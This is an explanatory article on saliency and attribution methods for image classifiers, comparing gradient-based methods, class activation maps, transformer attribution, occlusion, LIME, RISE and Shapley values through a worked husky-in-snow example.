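# Saliency and attribution methods for image classifiers: how they find the regions behind a prediction, and how reliable they are

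## What it means for part of an image to be responsible for a prediction

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "husky" or "washbasin". It is usually a neural network with millions of numerical weights learned from labelled photographs, and nobody can tell from those weights why it made a particular prediction. An attribution method explains the classifier's prediction for a single image by scoring how responsible each part of the image is for it. A saliency map shows these scores as a picture, with one score per pixel or region. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a saliency map to find out why a network reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. They found the high scores on the only black sheep, and suspected that the training data contained few black sheep.

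In the study of human vision, a saliency map marks the places in a picture that people's eyes go to first. The saliency maps discussed here are meant to show which regions are behind a classifier's prediction, and a patch of background that no viewer would glance at can be responsible for the whole prediction. In practice the two senses may overlap. *Feature salience* (2026) reports experiments that made parts of images lighter or darker, or added watermarks. The importance that attribution methods gave a feature depended most on how much it stood out, but also on how useful it was for the task.

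The application to deep networks began in late 2013 with two papers. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed the derivative of a class's score with respect to every pixel, which takes a single backward pass through the network, and drew the size of that derivative as a "class saliency map". They noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar technique in 2010 for Bayesian classification. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, to find out whether the network was identifying the object or just using its surroundings. In a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face made the probability of "pomeranian" drop sharply, and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".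 Differentiating the score and covering parts of the image are still the two basic approaches in the field.

### The score, the regions and the fill

A classifier is a function f that takes a long list of pixel values x and outputs one number per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on. An attribution method explains a single number, called the target score. This is usually the output for the predicted class, but it can be the output for another class, such as "cow" when the classifier predicted "sheep".

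The target score is usually either the logit, which is the raw number the network computes for a class, or the probability, which comes from rescaling the logits of all classes so that they are positive and sum to one. The probability of "husky" can therefore rise when evidence for "wolf" is removed, even if the "husky" logit stays the same. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated images typical of a class, while Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability. Two maps of the same prediction can differ because they use different scores, even when the attribution method is the same.

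An attribution method must also define the parts it scores. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels, and a single pixel seldom matters much. Many methods therefore score regions, which are groups of pixels treated as one unit. A region can be a square patch, the outline of an object, or a superpixel, which is a connected group of similarly coloured pixels found by automatic segmentation. The choice of regions affects the result. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered one picture with grey squares of various sizes, and the resulting map concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

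Ideally, we would measure a region's effect on a prediction by running the classifier without that region. An ordinary classifier cannot accept an image with a hole, so the region has to be replaced with something else. This replacement is called masking, and the fill is called the baseline. The baseline can be black, grey, the average colour of the dataset, a blurred copy, or a patch painted by a generative model. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) identified 26 explanation methods that work by simulating removal. The methods differ in how they simulate it, which output they track and how they summarise the results. Some fills remove less than they appear to. Blurring, for example, leaves a large smooth object such as a mountain mostly intact, as Covert and colleagues point out.

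"The score without the snow" is therefore always the score with something specific in the snow's place. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude more generally that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a heatmap is hard to interpret when it is published without those assumptions.

### A husky in the snow

An invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A photograph of a husky has three regions, the head (H), the body (B) and the snow (S). The target score is the probability of "husky", and some fixed fill covers whatever is masked. Three regions give eight combinations:

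| Regions left visible | Husky score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| H | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 |
| S | 0.3 |
| H and B | 0.9 |
| H and S | 0.7 |
| B and S | 0.5 |
| H, B and S (the whole photo) | 0.8 |

The measured importance of the snow depends on which images are compared. One natural test reveals only the snow and compares the result with the fully masked image. The score rises from 0 to 0.3, so the snow contributes +0.3. An equally natural test starts from the whole photo and masks the snow. The score rises from 0.8 to 0.9, so the snow contributes −0.1. Covert and colleagues list both rules among those in use, calling them "include individual" and "remove individual". The table allows two more comparisons. Adding the snow to the head alone raises the score by 0.1, and adding it to the body alone raises it by 0.3.

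All four numbers are correct. Perhaps the classifier treats snow as evidence of sled dogs when the image shows little else, and as evidence of wolves when it also shows a whole dog-like animal. Whatever the reason, the effect of the snow depends on what else is in the image, so we can judge its importance only relative to that other content.

Real classifiers behave like this. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) tested ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, on a picture of a washbasin. The network gave "washbasin" a confidence of 0.6 on the whole image and 0.757 on a subset of its pixels with the rest masked, so the remaining pixels lowered the score. In another picture, a small set of pixels was enough for the class "ladybug", but restoring at most twenty more changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt.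 The complete photograph was again classified as a ladybug.

A saliency map gives each region one number, which is not enough to reproduce a table like this one. Adding the scores of the regions revealed alone would give the whole photo 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is not a possible probability. Ancona and colleagues proved for five well-known methods that the pixel scores add up correctly for every subset of pixels only if the model behaves linearly, meaning that each pixel has the same effect whatever the others are. For any other model, every map is a summary that leaves something out. The best-known summary, the Shapley value, averages a region's effect over all the orders in which the regions could be revealed.

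### Four questions behind one heatmap

People tend to read a heatmap as showing "what mattered", which can mean at least four things: sensitivity, contribution, sufficiency and necessity. A heatmap that is right about one can be wrong about the others.

Sensitivity is how much the target score changes for a very small change in a pixel. The derivative measures it, and the maps of Simonyan and colleagues show it. Ancona and colleagues use an investment example to show how sensitivity differs from contribution. Suppose that capital in ten years equals 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and that someone has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar would return more in the second investment. But the first contributed more, supplying $105,000 of the final $115,000. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial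 intelligence methods* (2022) notes that the units also differ, since sensitivity is an amount of output per unit of input and contribution is an amount of output.

A derivative can also be zero for a feature that produced the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then levels off. Where the function is flat, its derivative is zero, although the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, when a network already gives "husky" a probability near 1, small changes to the head may barely affect its output. The table above doesn't measure sensitivity to small changes, because it records each region only as wholly visible or wholly masked.

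Contribution is the amount of the target score that a region accounts for, relative to a baseline. This is probably what most people want from a heatmap, but it is the least well defined of the four. The snow's +0.3 and its −0.1 are both contributions. Choosing between them or averaging them requires a rule for dividing joint effects among regions, and the table does not contain one.

Sufficiency is defined for sets of regions rather than single regions. A set is sufficient if it keeps the target score above a chosen threshold when everything else is masked. At a threshold of 0.55, the head is sufficient by itself. At 0.45, the head is still sufficient, but so are the body and snow together, which don't overlap with it. At 0.85, only the head and body together are sufficient, and the whole photo fails because it scores only 0.8. Kelly and Chockler instead require the target class to keep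 the highest score, and they look for sets from which no pixel can be dropped. For the washbasin, this gave a very small patch with a confidence of 0.04, which was still higher than that of any other class. Such a patch may not explain a prediction made at 0.6, and they add a version of the definition with a minimum confidence.

Necessity is the fall in the target score when a set of regions is masked and the rest stay in place. Masking the head lowers the husky score from 0.8 to 0.5, so the head's necessity is 0.3. The snow's necessity is −0.1, the same figure as before, because for a single region necessity and the "remove individual" rule are the same calculation. Masking the head and body together lowers the score by 0.5. Masking the head and snow together lowers it by 0.6, the most of any pair, even though the snow is the only region whose removal on its own raises the score.

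A set of pixels can be sufficient for a prediction without being very necessary, because the image may contain the same evidence elsewhere. At the threshold of 0.45, the head alone is enough, but the body and snow also reach the threshold without it. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a pixel can have a strong local effect on the output while other parts of the image carry the same information, so a gradient map, which measures sensitivity, does not show which pixels would be enough.

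### Faithfulness and plausibility

Once we have decided what a map should show, we still have to check whether what it shows is true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two standards that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model relies on, while plausibility is how well it matches what a person finds convincing. For images, that is roughly what a person would point to.

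A faithful map can differ from a plausible one when a classifier relies on something unexpected. Petsiuk and colleagues imagine a network that recognises a car partly by the road under it. A faithful map would highlight the road, and would therefore score worse against a box that a person has drawn around the car. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to locate objects in a public competition, with an error rate of 46.4 per cent. That is a respectable result for a network trained without object outlines, but it is evidence about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

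People also cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also warn against judging faithfulness by how well people perform with an explanation's help. Their fictional counterexample is a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it decides.

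Faithfulness is also always relative to a particular model. Żołna, Geras and Cho (2018), in *Classifier-Agnostic Saliency Map Extraction*, describe a dataset in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier could use only the left copy and another only the right, with equal accuracy, and their faithful maps would not overlap. This case is deliberately extreme, but Trędowicz and colleagues found milder versions in real networks, where different architectures often needed different regions to preserve their outputs. A map of what one classifier used is different from a map of everything in the image that could help to identify a husky, though it is reasonable to want the second kind too.

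Researchers can't observe a model's reasons directly, so they measure faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open validation problem. For images, two of the most common proxies are the insertion and deletion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues. Both use a saliency map's ranking of the pixels or regions. For the deletion curve, researchers mask the pixels or regions one after another, most important first, and plot the target score against the fraction removed. For the insertion curve, they start with a fully masked or blurred image and reveal the pixels or regions in the same order. The area under each curve summarises it, and Petsiuk and colleagues count a small deletion area and a large insertion area as signs of a good map.

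If a map ranks the regions of the husky image in the order head, body, snow, deleting them in that order lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0. Inserting them in the same order raises the score from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, before it falls to 0.8. If the three regions are equal in size and straight lines join the points, the area under the deletion curve is 0.40 and the area under the insertion curve is about 0.63.

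## Pixel scores computed from inside the network

A neural network turns pixels into class scores through layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the result to the next layer. Anyone with a copy of the network can work backward through the layers to compute the derivative of the target score with respect to every pixel. This backward pass takes about as long as one or two ordinary runs of the classifier, however many pixels there are. Covering the pixels one at a time would take about 50,000 runs for an image of the usual size.

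These methods are fast but need access to the network's internals, so someone who can only submit pictures to a classifier and see its answers cannot compute any of the maps described below.

### The gradient and its noise

The gradient is the full list of these derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues justified it by comparison with a linear model, in which the target score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

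f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀.

A colour pixel has red, green and blue values, so the class score has three derivatives at each pixel, and a saliency map can show the largest of them in absolute value. Taking the absolute value removes the sign, so a bright spot on the map may mark a pixel that would lower the score if it were made brighter.

Gradient maps usually look speckled, with high scores on pixels scattered over the image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, or the derivative may fluctuate so sharply that its value at any single image means little. To test the second idea, they moved in small steps from one image to another that looked identical to a person. The network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel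 changed significantly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image many times and average the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), where M is the gradient map and n the number of noisy copies.

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values worked well, and that the maps changed little beyond 50 noisy copies. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, but averages it over images close to the original. Their evidence that it improves on the plain gradient was visual, as they inspected 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent. This is evidence that the maps look plausible, but if a network did rely on scattered pixels, a cleaner map could be less accurate.

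### From sensitivity to contribution

In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its weight times its value, as in the investment example. Gradient times input applies the same multiplication to a deep network, giving pixel i the score xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. The implied baseline is an image of zeros, which is usually black. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network classifies the ball correctly. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map when the gradient has none, so some of the map's sharpness does not come from the network.

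Multiplying by the input does not solve the problem of saturation, where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Between the baseline x = 0 and the input x = 2, the output rises by 1 and only x changes, so the contribution of x should be 1. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and gradient times input is 0. SmoothGrad also gives a value close to 0 unless the noise is large enough to push some samples below x = 1.

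Integrated gradients, the method that the same paper introduces, collects derivatives along the whole way from the baseline to the image. For a black baseline x′, the path is a series of images that starts black and brightens evenly into the photograph x. The score of pixel i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the example, the path passes through the values 2t. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path, where 2t is below 1, and 0 for the rest. The integral is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be.

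This is a case of a general property called completeness, which means that the pixel scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in the output from the baseline to the image. For the husky photograph, with the fixed fill as the baseline, they would sum to 0.8. In practice, a computer replaces the integral with a sum over steps, usually 20 to 300. Completeness lets a user check this approximation by comparing the total of the scores with the actual change in output, and add steps if the two disagree.

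Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose a function outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and both baselines are 0. Along the straight path from the baseline, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients credits it with the entire output of 1. The Shapley value averages over the orders in which the inputs can be switched from their baselines to their actual values, so it credits each with ½. *Axiomatic Attribution* calls the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

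The attributions also depend on the choice of baseline. The paper recommends a baseline that contains no signal and scores near zero. It uses a black image, but notes that random noise would also qualify. With a black baseline, the black ball still gets zero attribution, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel. Integrated gradients thus measures contribution relative to one baseline and one path.

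### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation scores pixels without using derivatives. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Bach and colleagues designed it in 2015 to compute how much single pixels contribute in image classifiers. It starts with the target score as the "relevance" of the output and distributes that relevance over the units of the layer below, then layer by layer down to the pixels. The total relevance should be the same in every layer, a requirement known as conservation.

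The basic propagation rule, the ε-rule, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each input supplied. If unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ and has relevance Rⱼ, input i receives

Rᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢ Rⱼ / (zⱼ + ε),

where the sum covers all the units that i feeds into. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and two inputs that supply 5 and −1, so that z = 4. The inputs receive 2.5 and −0.5. If they had supplied 5 and −4.9, z would be only 0.1 and the shares would be 100 and −98. The small number ε, which takes the sign of z, keeps such near-cancellations from producing enormous scores.

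Nonlinear units with one input and one output pass their relevance down unchanged. The constant term bⱼ also takes a share, sometimes all of it. In the saturation example, the hidden unit max(0, 1 − x) equals 0 at x = 2, so the final output of 1 comes entirely from the constant. The ε-rule therefore gives all the relevance to the constant and none to x. *Axiomatic Attribution* says that relevance propagation uses a baseline to get past flat regions, but this depends on the rule.

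The ε-rule requires little extra computation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a form of it, equivalent up to a rescaling of each layer, that needs only one backward pass. This form multiplies the input by a gradient computed with altered rules at the nonlinear layers. The result measures contribution as the chosen rules define it. Because the rules apply to individual layers, two networks that compute the same function can receive different maps.

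Guided backpropagation differs from ordinary backpropagation only in how it treats rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, z). Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. The deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus instead lets through only positive backward signals. Guided backpropagation imposes both conditions. If a ReLU had a positive input and receives a backward signal of −2, ordinary backpropagation keeps the −2 and guided backpropagation replaces it with 0.

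Discarding the negative signals produces very crisp pictures. But the result is no longer a derivative of the target score, and it doesn't divide any amount of output among the pixels, so it answers none of the four questions exactly. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) applied this method to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "cat" was almost the same as the map for "dog". Later proofs explain how rules of this kind can produce maps that don't depend on the class.

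### Class activation maps and their coarse grid

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where that filter's pattern occurs. A layer with 512 filters has 512 feature maps, or channels. Deeper layers respond to larger and more meaningful patterns, such as object parts, but their feature maps are coarser.

Class activation mapping, or CAM, exploits a design in which the network averages each final feature map Aₖ over its Z grid cells and computes the logit as a weighted sum of those averages. Leaving out any constant term and changing the order of summation gives

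logit = Σₖ wₖ × (1/Z) Σ Aₖ(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ [Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)],

where the sums without a subscript run over the grid cells. The expression in square brackets is the map. Its values average exactly to the logit, so CAM measures how much each cell of the final grid contributes. The drawback is that most networks need rebuilding and retraining before it applies. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, the rebuilt version of the network VGG-16 chose the wrong class for 33.4 per cent of images, against 30.4 per cent for the original.

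Grad-CAM removes this restriction by computing the channel weights from the gradient. For a target logit y,

wₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), and map(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(i, j)).

The first formula averages the derivative over each channel's grid, and the second adds up the channels, weighted by those averages, and sets negative totals to zero. A region that lowers the score, like the snow in the full husky photograph, therefore looks the same on the map as one that has no effect. Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a backward pass only as far as the chosen layer. On networks built for CAM it gives the CAM map, and on other networks it approximates each cell's contribution.

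The final convolutional layer of VGG-16 produces a 14 by 14 grid, so each cell corresponds to a 16 by 16 pixel square in a 224 by 224 image. Software enlarges the grid to the size of the image by smooth interpolation, which creates the map's soft contours. A cell's value may also depend on pixels well outside its square, because every convolution mixes in neighbouring cells. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, but that detail has the same weaknesses as guided backpropagation.

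### How the weighting and the layer change the map

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a whole channel, which treats the channel as having the same effect everywhere. Suppose a channel has the value 2 in two cells, one on the husky's head and one on the snow, and the derivatives there are 0.4 and −0.2. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 0.1 and gives both cells a score of 0.2, so its map shows the snow supporting the prediction as much as the head does. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell's value by its own derivative, gives the head 0.8 and the snow −0.4, which it then sets to zero, leaving the snow blank on the map.

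*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives HiResCAM a theoretical basis. It proves that HiResCAM's scores, before the negative ones are set to zero, are the Shapley values of the cells if a linear approximation replaces the part of the network above the chosen layer. The result is weaker than it may sound, because in a linear function each cell has the same effect whatever order the cells are added in, so there are no joint effects to divide among them.

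Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) place Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on one scale in *SVD-Fusion CAM*. They arrange a layer's derivatives in a matrix with a row for each cell and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every value in a column with the column's average, while HiResCAM leaves the matrix unchanged. Their method breaks the matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength, and keeps the strongest one to three. It takes 3 per cent longer than Grad-CAM.

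They compared the three weightings on brain scans with outlined tumours. The score was the share of each map that fell inside the tumour divided by the tumour's share of the image, so chance would give 1. At the final layer the medians were 1.65 for Grad-CAM, 2.02 for HiResCAM and 2.19 for their method. However, even the five strongest patterns held only 63 to 69 per cent of the gradient's energy, the sum of its squared values. Their map is thus more concentrated on the tumour than HiResCAM's but further from the network's measured derivatives. The score also measures plausibility, or agreement with the outline, and a classifier may use the swelling around a tumour, which lies outside it.

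The weighting makes no difference when the chosen layer feeds directly into the averaging step, as the last block of a ResNet does. Every cell in a channel then has the same derivative, so all three methods produce the same map up to scale. Getting a different map requires choosing a different layer.

The layer also limits the map's detail. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues calculate how many cells a target covers by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells in the grid. Pituitary tumours filled an average of 1.41 per cent of the scan area, which is 0.9 of a cell on the final 8 by 8 grid and 12.7 cells on an earlier 30 by 30 grid. They argue from geometry that a target must cover about four cells before a map can reliably place its peak inside it. Grad-CAM at the final layer put its highest score inside a pituitary tumour in 1.3 per cent of scans. Their own weighting did so in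 7.3 per cent at that layer and 27.7 per cent when they added the finer grid.

Adding layers helped only when the weights varied from cell to cell. Combining the same two grids with such weights raised the share of peaks inside tumours of all types from 25.8 to 43.3 per cent. With a single weight per channel, the share fell from 20.5 to 18.7 per cent.

Earlier layers have finer grids but are less specific to the class. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) built a network in which the average of a class's final feature maps is identical to its Grad-CAM map. They followed this average through the layers for a photograph of a stork. The early maps highlighted the background grass, but this highlighting faded after the ninth layer. A user who picks an early layer to get a sharper map may therefore see regions that later layers suppress.

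### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch as a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches' contents. The weights are positive and sum to one, so displaying them can seem to explain the prediction.

Raw attention is not an attribution because it doesn't refer to any target score, so the weights are the same whether one wants to explain "husky" or "wolf". *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights also cover only one step of the calculation. They leave out the contents that the layer mixes and everything that later components do with the mixture. A patch can have a weight of 0.9 and add almost nothing because its contents are close to zero.

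Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers together to trace where information could have come from. If 0.5 of a patch's mixture comes from a second patch, and 0.4 of that patch's mixture came from a third in the layer below, that route adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the third patch's score. The map is still the same for every class.

Gradient-weighted rollout makes the map specific to a class. It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the target score with respect to that weight, then combines the layers. It keeps only positive values, so it cannot show evidence against the prediction. Both kinds of rollout give one score per patch, and Achtibat and colleagues report checkerboard patterns in the maps.

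AttnLRP extends relevance propagation to operations that the older rules handled badly. An attention layer multiplies weights by contents, and AttnLRP splits each product's relevance equally between the two factors. This is the Shapley split with a baseline of zero, because the product is zero if either factor is zero. Relevance passes unchanged through the steps that rescale a patch's numbers to a standard range. The softmax function, which produces the attention weights, gives equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so its rule needs a constant term that absorbs some relevance.

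The method computes a signed contribution for every pixel in a single backward pass, but it needs tuning. Achtibat and colleagues found that the ε-rule gives noisy maps on vision transformers, so they use a variant, the γ-rule, whose parameter they describe as crucial. In their removal tests, switching rules accounted for most of the gain over an earlier version of relevance propagation. *Revisiting LRP* also objects that such methods violate conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, the part of a transformer's input that records where each patch belongs.

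Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, start from the noise in the gradient itself. They write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is the linear operation that the layer applies to this particular input, for example mixing patches with the attention weights it has just computed. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

derivative of F = L(X) + (derivative of L)X.

The second part can be much larger than the first. For example, let F(x) = g(x)x with g(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x). The first part of the derivative, g(x), stays within 1 per cent of 1, but near x = 1 the second part, g′(x)x, swings between about −10 and 10. DAVE drops the second part in every layer and keeps the combined linear operation W.

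Next it computes W for 50 copies of the image, each with slight noise and a random rotation of up to 20 degrees, then rotates the results back and averages them. The patch boundaries don't rotate with the image, so the grid patterns they cause are misaligned once the results are rotated back, and they largely average out. Patterns that follow the object remain. Multiplying the average by the input gives a contribution for each pixel.

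These steps also remove some of what the network does. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge that the grid patterns contribute to the model's overall behaviour, and drop them because they vary little from image to image. DAVE also treats the attention weights as fixed, so if the husky's ears cause the network to attend to its face, the ears get no credit for that. Wróbel and colleagues argue that averaging over nearby images restores the stable part of such effects, but the average still has no term for a pixel's influence on the attention weights. DAVE's maps may be more stable than the gradient partly because they describe less of the network.

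None of the methods above measures sufficiency or necessity, because none runs the classifier with some regions masked and the others intact. In the table, a round is one forward and one backward pass.

| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Cost of one map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity | Gradients at the pixels | 1 round |
| Gradient times input | Contribution relative to zero, exact for linear models | Gradients at the pixels | 1 round |
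| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity averaged over nearby images | Gradients at the pixels | About 50 rounds |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Gradients at the pixels | 20 to 300 rounds |
| Relevance propagation, AttnLRP | Contribution as the rules define it | Weights and activations of every layer | 1 round with altered rules |
| Guided backpropagation | None of the four exactly | Control of the backward pass at each ReLU | 1 round |
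| CAM | Contribution of grid cells | Final feature maps and class weights of a suitable network | 1 forward pass |
| Grad-CAM, HiResCAM | Approximate contribution of grid cells | Feature maps and gradients at one layer | 1 forward and a partial backward pass |
| Attention rollout | None of the four | Attention weights of every layer | 1 forward pass |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | Rough positive contribution of patches | Attention weights and their gradients | 1 round |
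| DAVE | Contribution with attention held fixed | Control of every layer | About 50 rounds |

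## Region scores computed by hiding parts of the image

One way to explain a prediction is to mask part of the image, run the classifier again and see how the target score changes. This requires only the ability to submit images and read the scores, so it works even if the network's weights are secret. It takes many runs of the classifier, and the methods differ mainly in which regions they mask together and how they turn the resulting scores into one number per region.

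### Sliding a window

Occlusion masks one region of the image at a time and measures how much the target score drops. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square. If v(T) is the target score when only the regions in the set T are visible, and N is the set of all regions, then the occlusion score of region i is v(N) − v(N \ {i}). For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving a 16-pixel square in steps of 16 pixels means running the classifier on 196 masked images, and steps of 8 pixels raise that to 729.

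For the husky photograph, masking one region at a time gives 0.3 for the head, 0.1 for the body and −0.1 for the snow. These values measure how much the prediction depends on each region when the others remain visible. An occlusion map of two huskies may therefore show both dogs as unimportant, since covering either one can leave the score unchanged. A method has to mask several regions at once to detect that the dogs matter.

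### LIME and RISE

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks random combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, make many copies with random superpixels greyed out, and run the classifier on every copy. They then choose one weight per superpixel to minimise

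Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]².

Here z is a masked copy, f(z) is the classifier's score for it, and g(z) is the sum of the weights of its visible superpixels. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the copy's distance D from the original image grows, so distant copies count less. To keep the explanation short, the algorithm first picks a few superpixels (ten in the paper's image example) using a regression technique that sets most weights to zero. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

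For the husky, fitting all eight combinations with equal importance and allowing a constant term gives

score ≈ 0.075 + 0.5 H + 0.2 B + 0.15 S,

where each letter is 1 if the region is visible and 0 if it is masked. The formula predicts 0.925 for the whole photo, which actually scores 0.8. The result also depends on σ. If σ is so small that only the whole photo and the three copies with one masked region count, the weights become 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the same as the occlusion scores. A setting that few readers of a heatmap will know about can therefore change the sign of the snow.

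Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limitations. A straight-line formula may fit badly if the classifier is strongly nonlinear even near the image, although users can measure the error of the fit. Hiding superpixels also can't reveal the reason for some predictions, such as when a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

Petsiuk and colleagues dispense with both the formula and the superpixels in RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation). They start with a coarse grid, keep each cell with probability p, enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position. The resulting masks have soft edges and dim parts of the picture to varying degrees. Switching single pixels on and off independently could make the score fluctuate erratically, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well. The score of a pixel λ is

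S(λ) = 1/(K·E[M(λ)]) × Σ f(image × Mₖ) Mₖ(λ),

where Mₖ is the k-th of K masks and E[M(λ)] is the pixel's average visibility. As Covert and colleagues explain, if every pixel is either fully visible or fully masked, this is the average target score over the masks that show the pixel.

With p = ½, the husky's regions score 0.75, 0.6 and 0.575. A region with no effect would score 0.5, the average over all eight combinations, so these scores are not contributions. A reader who sees only the snow's score can't tell that it is only slightly above that of an irrelevant region.

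### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides the earnings of a group among its members. In an image, the regions are the players and the target score is what they earn together. The regions appear one after another in a random order, and each receives the change in score that it causes on arrival. Its Shapley value is the average over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

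where n is the number of regions and the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i. The set T is the context in which region i appears.

The three regions of the husky photograph can be ordered in six ways. The snow comes first in two of them and adds 0.3 each time. It adds 0.1 when it comes second after the head and 0.3 when it comes second after the body. In the two orders where it comes last, it subtracts 0.1 each time. Its average contribution is 0.8/6, or about 0.133. The same calculation gives 0.483 for the head and 0.183 for the body.

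| Method | Head | Body | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking one region at a time | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| LIME, all combinations weighted equally | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| RISE, each region visible half the time | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.575 | 1.925 |
| Shapley value | 0.483 | 0.183 | 0.133 | 0.8 |

Occlusion and the Shapley value give different results for whether the snow helps the prediction, because occlusion measures the snow's effect only in a nearly complete photograph, while the Shapley value also includes its effect when most of the dog is hidden.

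The main argument for the Shapley value is that it follows from four axioms, which *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (Hamilton, Lundberg and colleagues, 2021) describes as requirements of fairness. Efficiency, another name for completeness, requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ means that no region is visible. Symmetry gives the same score to two regions that have the same effect in every context. The dummy axiom gives zero to a region that never changes the output. Linearity means that if two target scores are added together, so are their attributions. As Cai notes, the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four. In the table, only the Shapley row adds up to 0.8, and RISE also breaks the dummy axiom.

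The axioms apply only once a table of scores exists, so they don't determine which regions, fill or target score should be used to produce it. Later proofs show further limits on what Shapley values can reveal about a model. Fairness among players also doesn't obviously matter to someone who wants to know whether the snow hurt this prediction. The −0.1 from occlusion answers that question more directly.

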